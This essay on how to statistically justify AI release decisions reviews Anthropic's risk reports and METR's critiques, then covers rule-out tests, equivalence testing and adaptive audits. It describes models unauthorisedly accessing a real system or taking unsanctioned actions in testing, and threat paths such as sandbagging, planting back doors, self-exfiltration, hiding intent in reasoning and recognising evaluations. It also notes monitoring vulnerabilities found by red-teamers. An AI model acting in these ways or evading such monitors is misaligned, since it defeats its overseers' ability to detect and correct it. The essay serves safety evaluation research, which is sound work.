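| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Agreed, with doubts about some of the evidence |
| February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | Agreed, but found several subclaims weak |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, Model 2 | Low | Agreed as a best guess |

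In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for its earlier models. It said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

### An affirmative case without a margin

A rule-out test needs a margin and a cap on false approvals. Bowman and colleagues deliberately offered neither. They called their document a risk report because it described the level of risk they believed existed, without claiming to have reached a level fixed in advance. The later ratings are also in words, and "low" doesn't specify how much risk would have been too much. The reports are therefore closer to estimates than to tests, because they could be wrong but no result would count as failing.

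Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than audit those claims, and she wants them to publish enough of that evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions.

The timing also differs from what a rule-out standard would require. Anthropic planned to publish the Opus 4.6 report shortly after the model's launch, and the August report describes models already in use by 15 July. The company may well have gone through the same reasoning before each decision, but outsiders could check that reasoning only afterwards.

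### The August 2026 argument

Anthropic starts from eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including holding back effort on safety research, planting back doors in code, corrupting the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company's control. It then divides misalignment into three kinds: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones (context-dependent). For each kind, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would tend to do, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop the harm.

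| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist, and how harmful would it be? | Would safeguards stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | The expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

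The second row depends most on testing. Anthropic is only mildly confident that it could contain a pervasively misaligned model, so the low rating requires that no such model exists. Four arguments support Claim 3:

- Experience with earlier models makes severe pervasive misalignment unlikely, since Anthropic trained them in similar ways and never observed it.
- When Anthropic trained models to be pervasively misaligned on purpose, the results were not subtle, and the company doubts that ordinary training would go so far wrong.
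- The training of these particular models was somewhat unlikely to produce misalignment that stayed hidden until deployment.
- The alignment assessment would probably have found it.

Claim 1, which supports several of these arguments, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. A clean record is good evidence against misalignment if a model lacks this ability, because misalignment should then have shown up somewhere, but it is very weak evidence if the model has it. Claim 1 therefore plays the role that a power figure would play in a statistical test.

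Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report presented the company's prior expectations first and its alignment assessment second. Opening with covert capabilities instead makes it easier to see what the later argument depends on.

### Why more clean results don't replace Claim 1

Anthropic combines the four arguments for Claim 3 into a conclusion of "very unlikely", although on their own two support only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if they can fail separately, but it adds much less if one hidden fact could undermine several at once.

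Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model is pervasively misaligned, and a 10% chance that a misaligned model can fool every check. If it can't, each check catches it 95% of the time. No check raises a false alarm. One clean check lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 1.6%. Four clean checks lower it to 1.1%, and further checks hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from a model that can fool every check. Wrongly treating the four checks as independent would give a probability of about one in 20,000. If the chance that a misaligned model can fool every check were 1% instead of 10%, four clean checks would lower the probability of misalignment to about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evidence for Claim 1 is more useful than another clean audit.

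This weakness affects only some of Anthropic's evidence. The arguments from earlier models and from the alignment assessment depend on someone being able to catch the model misbehaving, whereas an argument that a training process gives a model little reason to become misaligned does not.

Claim 1 is also hard to test. Anthropic tested whether its models could take an action only 1% of the time, and they failed, but a model with strong covert capabilities might fail such a test on purpose. Training can help with this problem, as it did in the UK's sandbagging game. If models still failed at covert tasks after being trained on them, that would support Claim 1 considerably more strongly than if they failed when merely asked.

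A model's written reasoning is a main source of evidence about covert behaviour, but it may have become less reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) highlights a part of the August report about training that exposed this reasoning to pressure from graders. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, a model could learn to leave bad intentions out of it.

Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude may have found mistakes in the argument, but its approval is little evidence that Claude is safe, because a misaligned model with strong covert capabilities could write the same review as a benign one.

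### Admitted limitations and a higher rating

Anthropic lists four limitations, and each could reduce the power of its tests. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine Claim 1 directly. Evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks. Context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Finally, capabilities or dispositions might change suddenly as models grow, in which case a good record with earlier models would be a poor guide to the next one.

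Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising the rating from "very low" to "low", according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), though the company thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The incidents were not catastrophes, but they included worse behaviour than the audits before release had indicated, which suggested that the audits had less power than Anthropic had assumed. A developer that learns this should raise its estimate of undiscovered misalignment, even if it has found no new misaligned goal.

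In a related adjustment within Claim 3, Anthropic became less confident in the argument from deliberately misaligned models after a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It also acknowledged that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during the UK AI Security Institute's cyber testing. The August rating therefore left out some evidence about one of the two models it covered.

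### METR on the sensitivity of the assessment

In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was with the "sensitivity of the alignment assessment", which in statistical terms is its power. METR said that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and that the assessment had missed some low-severity misaligned behaviours, which suggested there could be similar ones nobody had found. It recommended more work on evaluation awareness and on whether models disguise misaligned reasoning.

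The missed behaviours are a small positive control that the assessment failed. Anthropic could fairly answer that the assessment was designed to find severe misalignment, so missing a minor fault doesn't mean it would miss a major one. This reply would be stronger with a detection rate for severe cases.

A later miss was more serious. Before employees could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools, Anthropic gave a team 24 hours to test its alignment. The team ran about a dozen lines of assessment in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals, according to hugobowne's summary, *Section 4a*. But the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, when Anthropic monitored the model's internal use. Anthropic planned to repeat and improve the process.

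### Evidence from use after release

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. Public use provides a far larger sample than any audit, and it comes from real situations. A post by OpenAI's alignment researchers on learning from real-world use similarly argues that some failures inevitably appear only once the full range of users has access to a model.

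How much harm a few weeks without reports can rule out depends on what share of harmful cases would come to light. Suppose a model did something seriously harmful once in a million conversations. Over 100 million conversations in its first weeks, it would do so about 100 times. If people recognised and reported 5% of those cases, the chance of hearing nothing would be under 1%. If only 1% came to light, that chance would be 37%. OpenAI's researchers try to raise the share that gets noticed by having reasoning models look for subtle signs in users' replies. They report that this can reveal misbehaviour the users were unaware of.

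Public use is least likely to reveal the slow, hidden harms that Anthropic worries about. A model that held back on safety research or planted a back door for a successor would probably not cause a public incident within weeks. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so its case for that model could not rely on evidence from public use.

In January 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system, and the incident went undiscovered until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the delay. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three other incidents. The January case was in a set of transcripts the scan had missed, and it surfaced only after Anthropic began gathering material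 to share with METR. The discovery doesn't contradict METR's remark in March, which concerned public deployment. But the incident had already happened by then, and neither Anthropic's report nor METR's review could take it into account.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The four are a useful but small positive control. If they were a random sample of such incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the search's detection rate would run from 40% to 100%. The search also relied on Claude to report misconduct by other Claude models, so it too depends partly on something like Claim 1.

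### The same rating for a different reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the pilot, METR (2025) also received written answers and other internal documents, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review. To its credit, it did neither, even though the review was critical.

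The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. This last doubt is about the statistical power of the whole report. If Anthropic would probably have given a more dangerous model the same rating, the rating is weak evidence about the model it had.

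The two verdicts are consistent, because a misaligned model that can't do much damage poses little risk. Suppose one analyst thinks a model has a 1% chance of being severely misaligned and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is. Another puts the chances at 20% and 1%. Both arrive at a risk of 0.2%. If the next model is equally likely to be misaligned but has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, the first analyst's estimate rises to 0.5% and the second's to 10%. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the July models is therefore weak evidence that they would agree about a much more capable one.

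Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, took a position close to METR's on Mythos Preview. In a post, Redwood questioned Anthropic's argument that the assessment would probably have caught coherent misalignment. But it did not consider current assessments crucial, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway.

This relies heavily on evidence about capabilities, which is getting weaker. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic based its finding about its models' ability to automate research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident about Model 2's capabilities than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered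 improvements. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, described the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

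A model could be much better at research than at deceiving an overseer, or the reverse. But developers also measure covert abilities with tests, which can become too easy or fail to draw out what a model can do. "The model isn't capable enough" is therefore often a negative finding and, like "the model isn't misaligned", needs evidence that the tests had the power to detect the problem.

### What would let the negative findings carry the conclusion

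Anthropic's case is better than a statement that its tests found nothing. The company sets out its reasoning step by step and identifies the assumptions most likely to fail. It makes only a modest claim about containing a pervasively misaligned model. It has also tested its audits on models with planted misalignment and disclosed the exercise in which the audit failed.

Anthropic's greater confidence about pervasive misalignment is reasonable too. If a model's misalignment were visible in only one audit session in 1,000, an audit the size of Mythos 5.1's would still have a 98% chance of including at least one such session. The planted model that Anthropic's audit missed misbehaved only in narrow circumstances, so that failure weakens the support for Claim 4 more than for Claim 3.

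For Claim 3 to support the conclusion without relying on limited capabilities, Anthropic would need to report how often its audit catches pervasively misaligned models that try to hide their misalignment. The overt saboteurs were a fair start, but there were only three and they didn't try to hide. The new test models would need abilities close to those of Mythos 5, and some would need to be benign so that the audit's false alarms could be counted. Anthropic would also need to state the level of risk it was trying to exclude, because without one even an excellent detection rate couldn't show that the audit was good enough.

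METR can reject a rule-out case without proving that the models are misaligned, and its examples of missed behaviour are enough to put the audit's sensitivity in doubt. But to support its own conclusion that the risk is low, METR would need evidence that a misaligned model trying hard to cause a catastrophe would probably fail, including evidence that its capability tests would have revealed a model able to succeed.

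OpenAI faces the same problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and discusses the limits of each. Two other OpenAI results are close to detection rates. One is the detection limit of one in 35,000 that Williams and colleagues calculated for an audit of ChatGPT traffic. The other is that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents flagged every case that employees had independently reported, along with others. This comparison covers only cases that people happened to notice, so it provides little evidence about how well the monitoring would catch a model trying to avoid notice.

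Outside testers have looked for such gaps at both companies. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and that another, working with someone from Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which shows that a capable attacker could get past each company's monitoring. They did not measure how often a misaligned model would find the same gaps.

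## Testing the assumption that a model is unsafe

Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "low" without specifying how much misbehaviour would have been too much. A rule-out test requires that limit, called the margin, because its null hypothesis is that the model misbehaves at least that much. The developer releases the model only if a model that bad would rarely have produced results as good as those observed.

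### The margin and the number of episodes

The margin has to be above zero, because no feasible test could exclude a model that misbehaves once in a billion episodes. The null includes every rate from the margin upwards, but the developer only has to do the calculation for the margin itself, because models with higher rates are easier to catch. If the margin is *r* and testers see no misbehaviour in *n* episodes, the developer can reject the null at the 5% level when

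(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small margins, this takes about 3 ÷ *r* episodes, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Beasley and Tamura discuss it in connection with drug safety, where the relevant harms are often extremely rare.

| Margin | Clean episodes needed at the 5% level | At the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

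The rule also works in reverse. Dividing three by the number of clean episodes gives the highest rate consistent with the data. If all 4,100 sessions in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 had been clean and independent, they would have ruled out only rates above about one in 1,400.

Requiring a perfect record blocks about 26% of the benign models in the running example. The developer can reduce that share by running more episodes and allowing a few flags. Each row below keeps false approvals at or just under 5% for a model at the 1% margin.

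| Flags allowed | Episodes needed | Benign models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 473 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 628 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% |

The developer has to pick a row before testing. Suppose it plans for 299 episodes, gets one flag, and then extends the test to 473 to use the second row. A model at the margin now has two chances to pass, which raises the false approval rate to 7.6%.

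The closer the margin is to the rate at which the judge flags benign models, the more episodes a test needs to avoid blocking many of them. If that rate were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, a test of 2,000 episodes could allow up to 12 flags and would still block about 21% of benign models.

### Why safety takes more data than hazard

In 1985 the biostatistician Irwin Bross published *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard* in the journal *Biometrics*. Steven Millard took up the comparison in the same journal two years later, in *Proof of Safety vs. Proof of Hazard*. Much of the difficulty of proving safety comes from sample size.

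The more often a model misbehaves, the less data it takes to prove it unsafe. If a model misbehaves in 10% of episodes, 29 episodes have a 95% chance of exposing it, and a developer that blocks at the first flag would wrongly block only 3% of benign models. But a developer that wants to prove a model safe has to rule out every rate of misbehavior down to the margin, including rates far lower than those of the models people worry about most. With a 1% margin, that takes at least 299 episodes, about ten times as many.

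The difference disappears if both tests have to separate the same two rates with the same error limits. In the running example, a developer with 628 episodes can ship models with up to two flags and keep both error rates at 5% or less, whichever hypothesis it calls the null. So proving safety is harder mainly because the margin is small, and a developer can make it easier by accepting a larger margin.

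### Equivalence tests

Medicine has a standard method for showing that a difference is small. The null hypothesis in an ordinary trial is that two treatments have the same effect, whereas in an equivalence trial, as *Trials to assess equivalence* explains, it is that they differ by at least a set amount. Investigators try to disprove this second null, which they can do by checking that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the acceptable range. For example, the maker of an alternative form of a drug has to show that measures of how the body handles it are within a factor of 1.25 of the original's.

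A drug's concentration in the blood can be too high or too low, so the maker has to rule out an unacceptable difference in both directions. A release test only has to rule out too high a misbehaviour rate, so the developer releases the model if the rate's upper confidence limit is below the margin.

van der Voet, Perry and colleagues (2011), in *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences*, faced the problem of finding a margin where no agreed figure existed. They wanted to compare genetically modified crops with conventional ones. Earlier researchers had used an arbitrary limit of 20% either way, or had tested only for any difference at all. van der Voet and colleagues proposed growing several commercial varieties with a history of safe use in the same trial and basing the limits on how much those varieties differed from one another.

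An AI developer could similarly measure several models already in wide use and require a new one to fall within their range. But van der Voet and colleagues point out that normal variation between varieties isn't the same as the maximum safe variation. For AI models, the standard could also drift. If each model is allowed to misbehave 10% more often than the last and then becomes the reference for the next, the permitted rate almost doubles in seven generations.

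They also suggest reporting more than pass or fail. One of their tests caps the "consumer's risk" of accepting a crop outside the limits, as a rule-out standard does. Another caps the "producer's risk" of rejecting an acceptable one, as a rule-in standard does. When neither test is conclusive, they look at which side of the limit the best estimate falls on. A model with one flag in 300 episodes has an estimated rate of 0.33%, so with a 1% margin they would label the result "equivalence more likely than not". This describes the evidence better than "passed" or "failed", but the developer still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to ship the model.

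### A regulator reverses the null

The European Food Safety Authority adopted this approach for pesticides and bees. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (Adriaanse, Arce and colleagues, 2023) sets out a series of tests that starts with laboratory studies and estimates of exposure. If those can't exclude a high risk to honey bees, the manufacturer can run a field study that compares colonies beside treated and untreated fields. EU risk managers had agreed that a pesticide should shrink colonies by no more than 10%, so in the field study the manufacturer has to disprove the starting assumption that the reduction is larger than that.

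Adriaanse and colleagues give several reasons for reversing the usual null hypothesis of no effect. A product reaches a field study only because earlier tests left open a high risk, so harm is a sensible starting assumption. Under the usual null, people often read an inconclusive study as "proof of safety", even though nobody has controlled the chance of that mistake. With the null reversed, an inconclusive study leaves the finding of high risk in place, while a good one can overturn it. The authority also no longer has to set a minimum sample size, because a manufacturer that runs too small a study hurts its own case.

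Regulators have much less need to police sample sizes when the null hypothesis is that a model is unsafe, because a small test makes that null harder to reject. Semenov, Elsas and colleagues (2013), in *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, report that field trials of genetically modified crops commonly aim for 70% or 80% power. They want applicants to justify their sample sizes in advance. One analysis they cite called for 20 fields a year over three years to detect a 1.5-fold difference in the numbers of other organisms. An applicant that used fewer fields would be more likely to miss a difference of that size, and under the usual null of no difference, that would count in its favour.

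Reversing the null did not make the authority especially strict. For field measurements of foraging, the guidance sets the significance level at 20%, so a product exactly at the 10% limit has a one-in-five chance of passing. For a laboratory test of bee behaviour, the guidance keeps the usual null but requires 80% power to detect a 10% increase in abnormal behaviour, so a product that causes that increase also has a one-in-five chance of passing. The two tests give bees similar protection at the limit, but the laboratory test does so only if someone checks its power, while the field test's significance level sets the protection directly.

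A stricter significance level would block many harmless products. Suppose colony sizes have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and a manufacturer compares 24 treated colonies with 24 untreated ones. A pesticide with no effect would fail about one time in five at the 20% significance level and almost half the time at 5%. *Using equivalence tests in higher tier studies of honey bees* (2024) accepts the reversed null as reasonable where earlier tests have shown an adverse effect, but raises uncertainties about using it in field studies. It examines data from 48 untreated colonies, half of them assigned to an imaginary product, so any failure to show equivalence would be a false block.

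Careless testing can also help the manufacturer, because although noisy measurements make it harder to show equivalence, bees that never encounter the pesticide make it easier. The guidance therefore requires researchers to confirm exposure, for example by measuring residues that enter the hive. Cage studies and studies that feed colonies dosed food must also include a group given a substance known to be toxic to bees. This positive control addresses Senn's worry about incompetent trials, which reversing the null does not solve.

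The guidance sets no margin for bumble bees and solitary bees, because risk managers had too little data to agree on an acceptable effect. Manufacturers will generally have to run field studies on these bees too, but until a margin is set, no result can show that the effect falls within it.

The authority had earlier reached similar conclusions case by case. When manufacturers submitted field studies that found no harm from neonicotinoid insecticides, the authority set them aside because they had too few replicates to override the laboratory evidence. *Review of field and monitoring studies* argues that the authority could instead have weighed such studies together with the other evidence. That is a fair criticism of any rule that treats weak evidence as no evidence, including a rule-out test with a fixed cut-off.

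Manufacturers have not yet had to meet the new standard across the EU. In a July 2025 presentation, *EFSA activities focused on protecting biodiversity*, Robinson listed the 2023 guidance as waiting for endorsement and noted that its 2013 predecessor had never been endorsed. In May 2026 the campaign group PAN Europe was still urging the European Commission to stop postponing votes on related rules and put the guidance into effect.

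### Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies the reversed null to claims that an AI model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. The null is that the model succeeds at or above a threshold rate, and an exact test uses the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials to determine whether to reject it. The calculation is the same for misbehaviour.

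They also adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each episode, the tester divides the probability of the results so far for a benign model by their probability for a model at the margin. In the running example, a clean episode multiplies this ratio by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, raising it by about 0.9%. A flag multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, cutting it by 90%. The developer ships the model if the ratio reaches 20 and blocks the release if it falls to one twentieth.

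A model with no flags would pass after 332 episodes, one with a single flag after 587, and one with two flags after 842. Two flags in the first 179 episodes would block a model. The test keeps both errors at or below 5%, and a benign model needs about 420 episodes on average, a third fewer than the 628 in a fixed test with the same error caps. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent. A model with no flags needs slightly more than the 299 episodes of the simplest fixed test because this test can continue after a flag without raising the false approval rate.

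Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent were underpowered for the policy claims attached to them. By the rule of three, for example, a model that fails all 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of almost 3%, so the result is weak support for a claim that the model succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts.

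Medicine has had a similar problem. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (1978) re-examined 71 clinical trials that had found no benefit from a treatment. Sixty-seven had more than a 10% chance of missing a real 25% improvement, and 50 had more than a 10% chance of missing a real 50% improvement.

Some AI evaluations have problems that a larger sample would not fix. A forum post, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, criticizes companies for usually not explaining why their results indicate safety, even when the models' scores on dangerous tasks seem high. Unless a company states a threshold and explains why it chose it, readers can't tell whether even a precise measurement supports the company's conclusion.

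### Betting against the model and the auditor

The test episodes so far have come from a fixed pool, but a good auditor follows up leads. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, 2026) study what an audit can establish when the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results and can stop at any time. Such audits often have only 10 to 50 cases. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable here, because an auditor that checks the result after every case and keeps going will eventually reject even a true null.

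Zhou and colleagues define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of use and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. They then test two null hypotheses together:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The auditor's null is that, within a set budget of cases, the auditor will have found a failure mode and will be sampling only from groups where the system fails. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

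If the auditor rejects neither, the audit is inconclusive.

Each test works like a series of bets. Suppose the threshold is 85% correct. To challenge the model's null, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system is right only 60% of the time on the chosen group. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.7, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.71. If the system meets the threshold, the stake doesn't grow on average, however the auditor chooses its cases, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore stop and reject the null at the 5% level as soon as the stake reaches 20, which could happen after as few as four wrong answers in a row.

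To test its own assumption that the model is unsafe, the auditor bets against it, for example by betting that the system is right 95% of the time. A right answer multiplies this stake by only 1.12 and a wrong one cuts it to a third, so it would take 27 right answers in a row for the stake to reach 20. The auditor can start these bets only once it has used up its budget of cases. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test could do better than chance before then, because an auditor that has found nothing so far might still find something with its remaining cases.

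The auditor can also improve its bets as it goes by estimating how often the system fails on each group, or it can spread its stake over many possible starting points to allow for a period of learning. Together, the two tests keep the overall error rate at 5% without any correction, because the two null hypotheses can't both be true.

The main theorem gives the condition under which passing the audit means that the system has no failure modes. The auditor's strategy must be consistent, meaning that if a failure mode exists, the auditor eventually settles on groups where the system fails. Then, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the model's null is true. An auditor can meet this condition by combining random sampling with a model that learns to predict failures.

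In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that did badly on chemistry questions. An auditor that already knew about the weakness could expose it in 15 to 25 cases, but auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed the system. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, because the auditors were not going to find the failure, but warn that readers could mistake them for evidence that the system was robust.

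In an ordinary rule-out test, too small a sample forces the developer to block release. Here, a weak auditor makes the system more likely to pass, because the claim that the auditor will find a failure is easier to reject. Suppose an auditor would find the failure in 60% of bad systems. The 5% cap applies only to those, and the other 40% could all pass, so the false approval rate could be as high as 43% (40% plus 5% of 60%). A developer would need to know the auditor's detection rate to treat a pass as ruling out misalignment, and could estimate that rate by testing the auditor on planted misalignment.

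The minimum size of a failure mode also matters. Zhou and colleagues set it at 5% of inputs in their experiments. This threshold suits their second experiment, in which a language model extracted information about patients' circumstances from clinical notes. The model was right 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Misalignment that appears only under a rare trigger could affect a far smaller share of inputs and would be much harder for an auditor to find.

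### Several kinds of misbehaviour

A release test usually looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose a rule-in developer tests ten kinds separately, with 300 episodes each and the same flag rates as before. If it blocks a model when any test gets two flags, it wrongly blocks 31% of benign models, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.5% per test, the developer blocks only when some test gets three flags, and the overall false block rate drops to 3.5%. But the chance that a test exposes a model with one of the ten kinds of misbehaviour falls from 80% to 58%. With 100 kinds, it would fall to 35%. So a rule-in developer that adds tests and corrects for them becomes less likely to catch each kind of misbehaviour it was already testing for.

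A rule-out developer doesn't need to correct for multiple tests if it ships a model only when the model passes every test. A model that misbehaves at the margin in even one way has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that misbehavior, so it has at most a 5% chance of shipping. Requiring a model to pass all ten tests does make it more likely that a benign model is held back.

| Rule for each of ten tests | Benign models blocked overall |
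|---|---|
| 299 episodes, no flags | 95% |
| 473 episodes, up to one flag | 58% |
| 773 episodes, up to three flags | 7.8% |

A rule-out standard for many kinds of misbehaviour is therefore practical only with large samples or very few false alarms. If each kind needs its own scenarios, the last row requires 7,730 episodes. Fewer episodes would be enough if graders could check the same ones for several kinds of misbehaviour.

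Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include two corrections for testing several capabilities, Bonferroni's and a less strict one from Simes. These matter when a developer wants to make a separate claim about each capability. If a model had ten capabilities exactly at the threshold, and the developer tested each at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one of them absent would be up to 40%. With Bonferroni's correction and a 1% threshold, each claim would need 528 clean trials instead of 299. If a single failed test were enough to block the model, the developer would not need a correction to decide whether to ship.

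Some researchers comparing crops had used another popular correction, which limits the share of reported differences that are false. Van der Voet and colleagues consider it inappropriate for showing equivalence because it does not limit how many real differences a study misses. An AI developer that used it could likewise report fewer false alarms while missing more misbehaviour.

The misbehaviour allowed under separate margins can also add up. A model that stayed just below 1% on each of ten kinds of misbehaviour could misbehave in nearly 10% of episodes overall. If the overall rate matters, the developer needs a margin for it as well.

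### Which situations the guarantee covers

All these guarantees apply only to situations like those the developer sampled. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about capabilities. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard set correctly, testers can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but the prediction may not hold for people's real tasks, which don't come from it. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that when an auditor writes its own test cases, a pass applies to the mix of cases it generated, which may differ from the mix in actual use.

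A small gap in coverage can weaken the guarantee a great deal. Suppose a developer has shown that its model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of episodes, but the tests represent only 95% of real use. If nothing is known about the other 5%, the model could misbehave every time there, so the developer can claim only that the overall rate is below about 6%. Even that assumes the model acts the same way in tests as in similar real situations, which a model that recognises tests might not do.

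## Choosing error rates from the costs of each mistake

A developer can't work out from test results what margin or significance level to use, and the usual 5% level is only a convention. One way to choose error rates is to start from how bad the consequences of each mistake would be.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model is misaligned, given everything the developer knows, including the test results. C_approve is the cost of a false approval and C_block the cost of a false block, each compared with making the right decision about the same model. The expected cost of shipping is *p* × C_approve, and the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × C_block. Shipping is cheaper when

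*p* < C_block ÷ (C_block + C_approve)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should ship any model that is more likely benign than misaligned. If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the developer should ship only if *p*, the probability that the model is misaligned, is below one in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

Suppose again that one candidate model in ten is misaligned and that the test wrongly blocks 5% of benign models. The odds of misalignment start at 1 to 9, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − power) ÷ 0.95. To get the odds below 1 to 1,000, the test can miss at most 0.95 × 9 ÷ 1,000, or 0.86%, of misaligned models, so it needs a power of about 99.1%. The table gives the power needed at other cost ratios and starting probabilities.

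| Cost of a false approval relative to a false block | Ship if *p* is below | Power needed if 1% of models are misaligned | If 10% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | No test needed | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 6% | 91.5% | 99.05% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The best tool in AuditBench identified planted behaviours in 58% of runs. If a release test had that power, a pass would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 4.7%. That would justify shipping only if a false approval were less than about 20 times as bad as a false block.

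Making misaligned models ten times rarer relaxes the requirement about as much as cutting the cost ratio tenfold. A developer whose tests can't reach 99% power might therefore do better to work on training methods that make misalignment less likely.

The rule also shows when each release standard makes sense. In the example with 300 episodes, a 10% starting probability becomes 0.7% after no flags, 6.9% after one and 43% after two. The rule-in developer's policy of shipping with up to one flag is best if a false approval is between about 1.3 and 13 times as bad as a false block. The rule-out developer's policy of shipping only with no flags is best if a false approval is between about 14 and 136 times as bad. Above that, even 300 episodes without a flag aren't enough to justify shipping. If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad, the developer would need 521 episodes without a flag.

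A very low threshold is also hard to meet because the calculation of *p* could be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates that *p* is 0.05%, but there is a 2% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the probability is still 10%. Overall, *p* is then about 0.25%, which is too high to ship at a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

### Page's case for asymmetry

The environmental economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that, for many environmental risks, one of the two mistakes does far more harm than the other. Adelman quotes the central passage in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*. Page compares a "benign hypothesis" with a "catastrophic hypothesis". Wrongly accepting the benign hypothesis leads to a catastrophe that far outweighs the product's modest benefits, while wrongly accepting the catastrophic one only loses those benefits.

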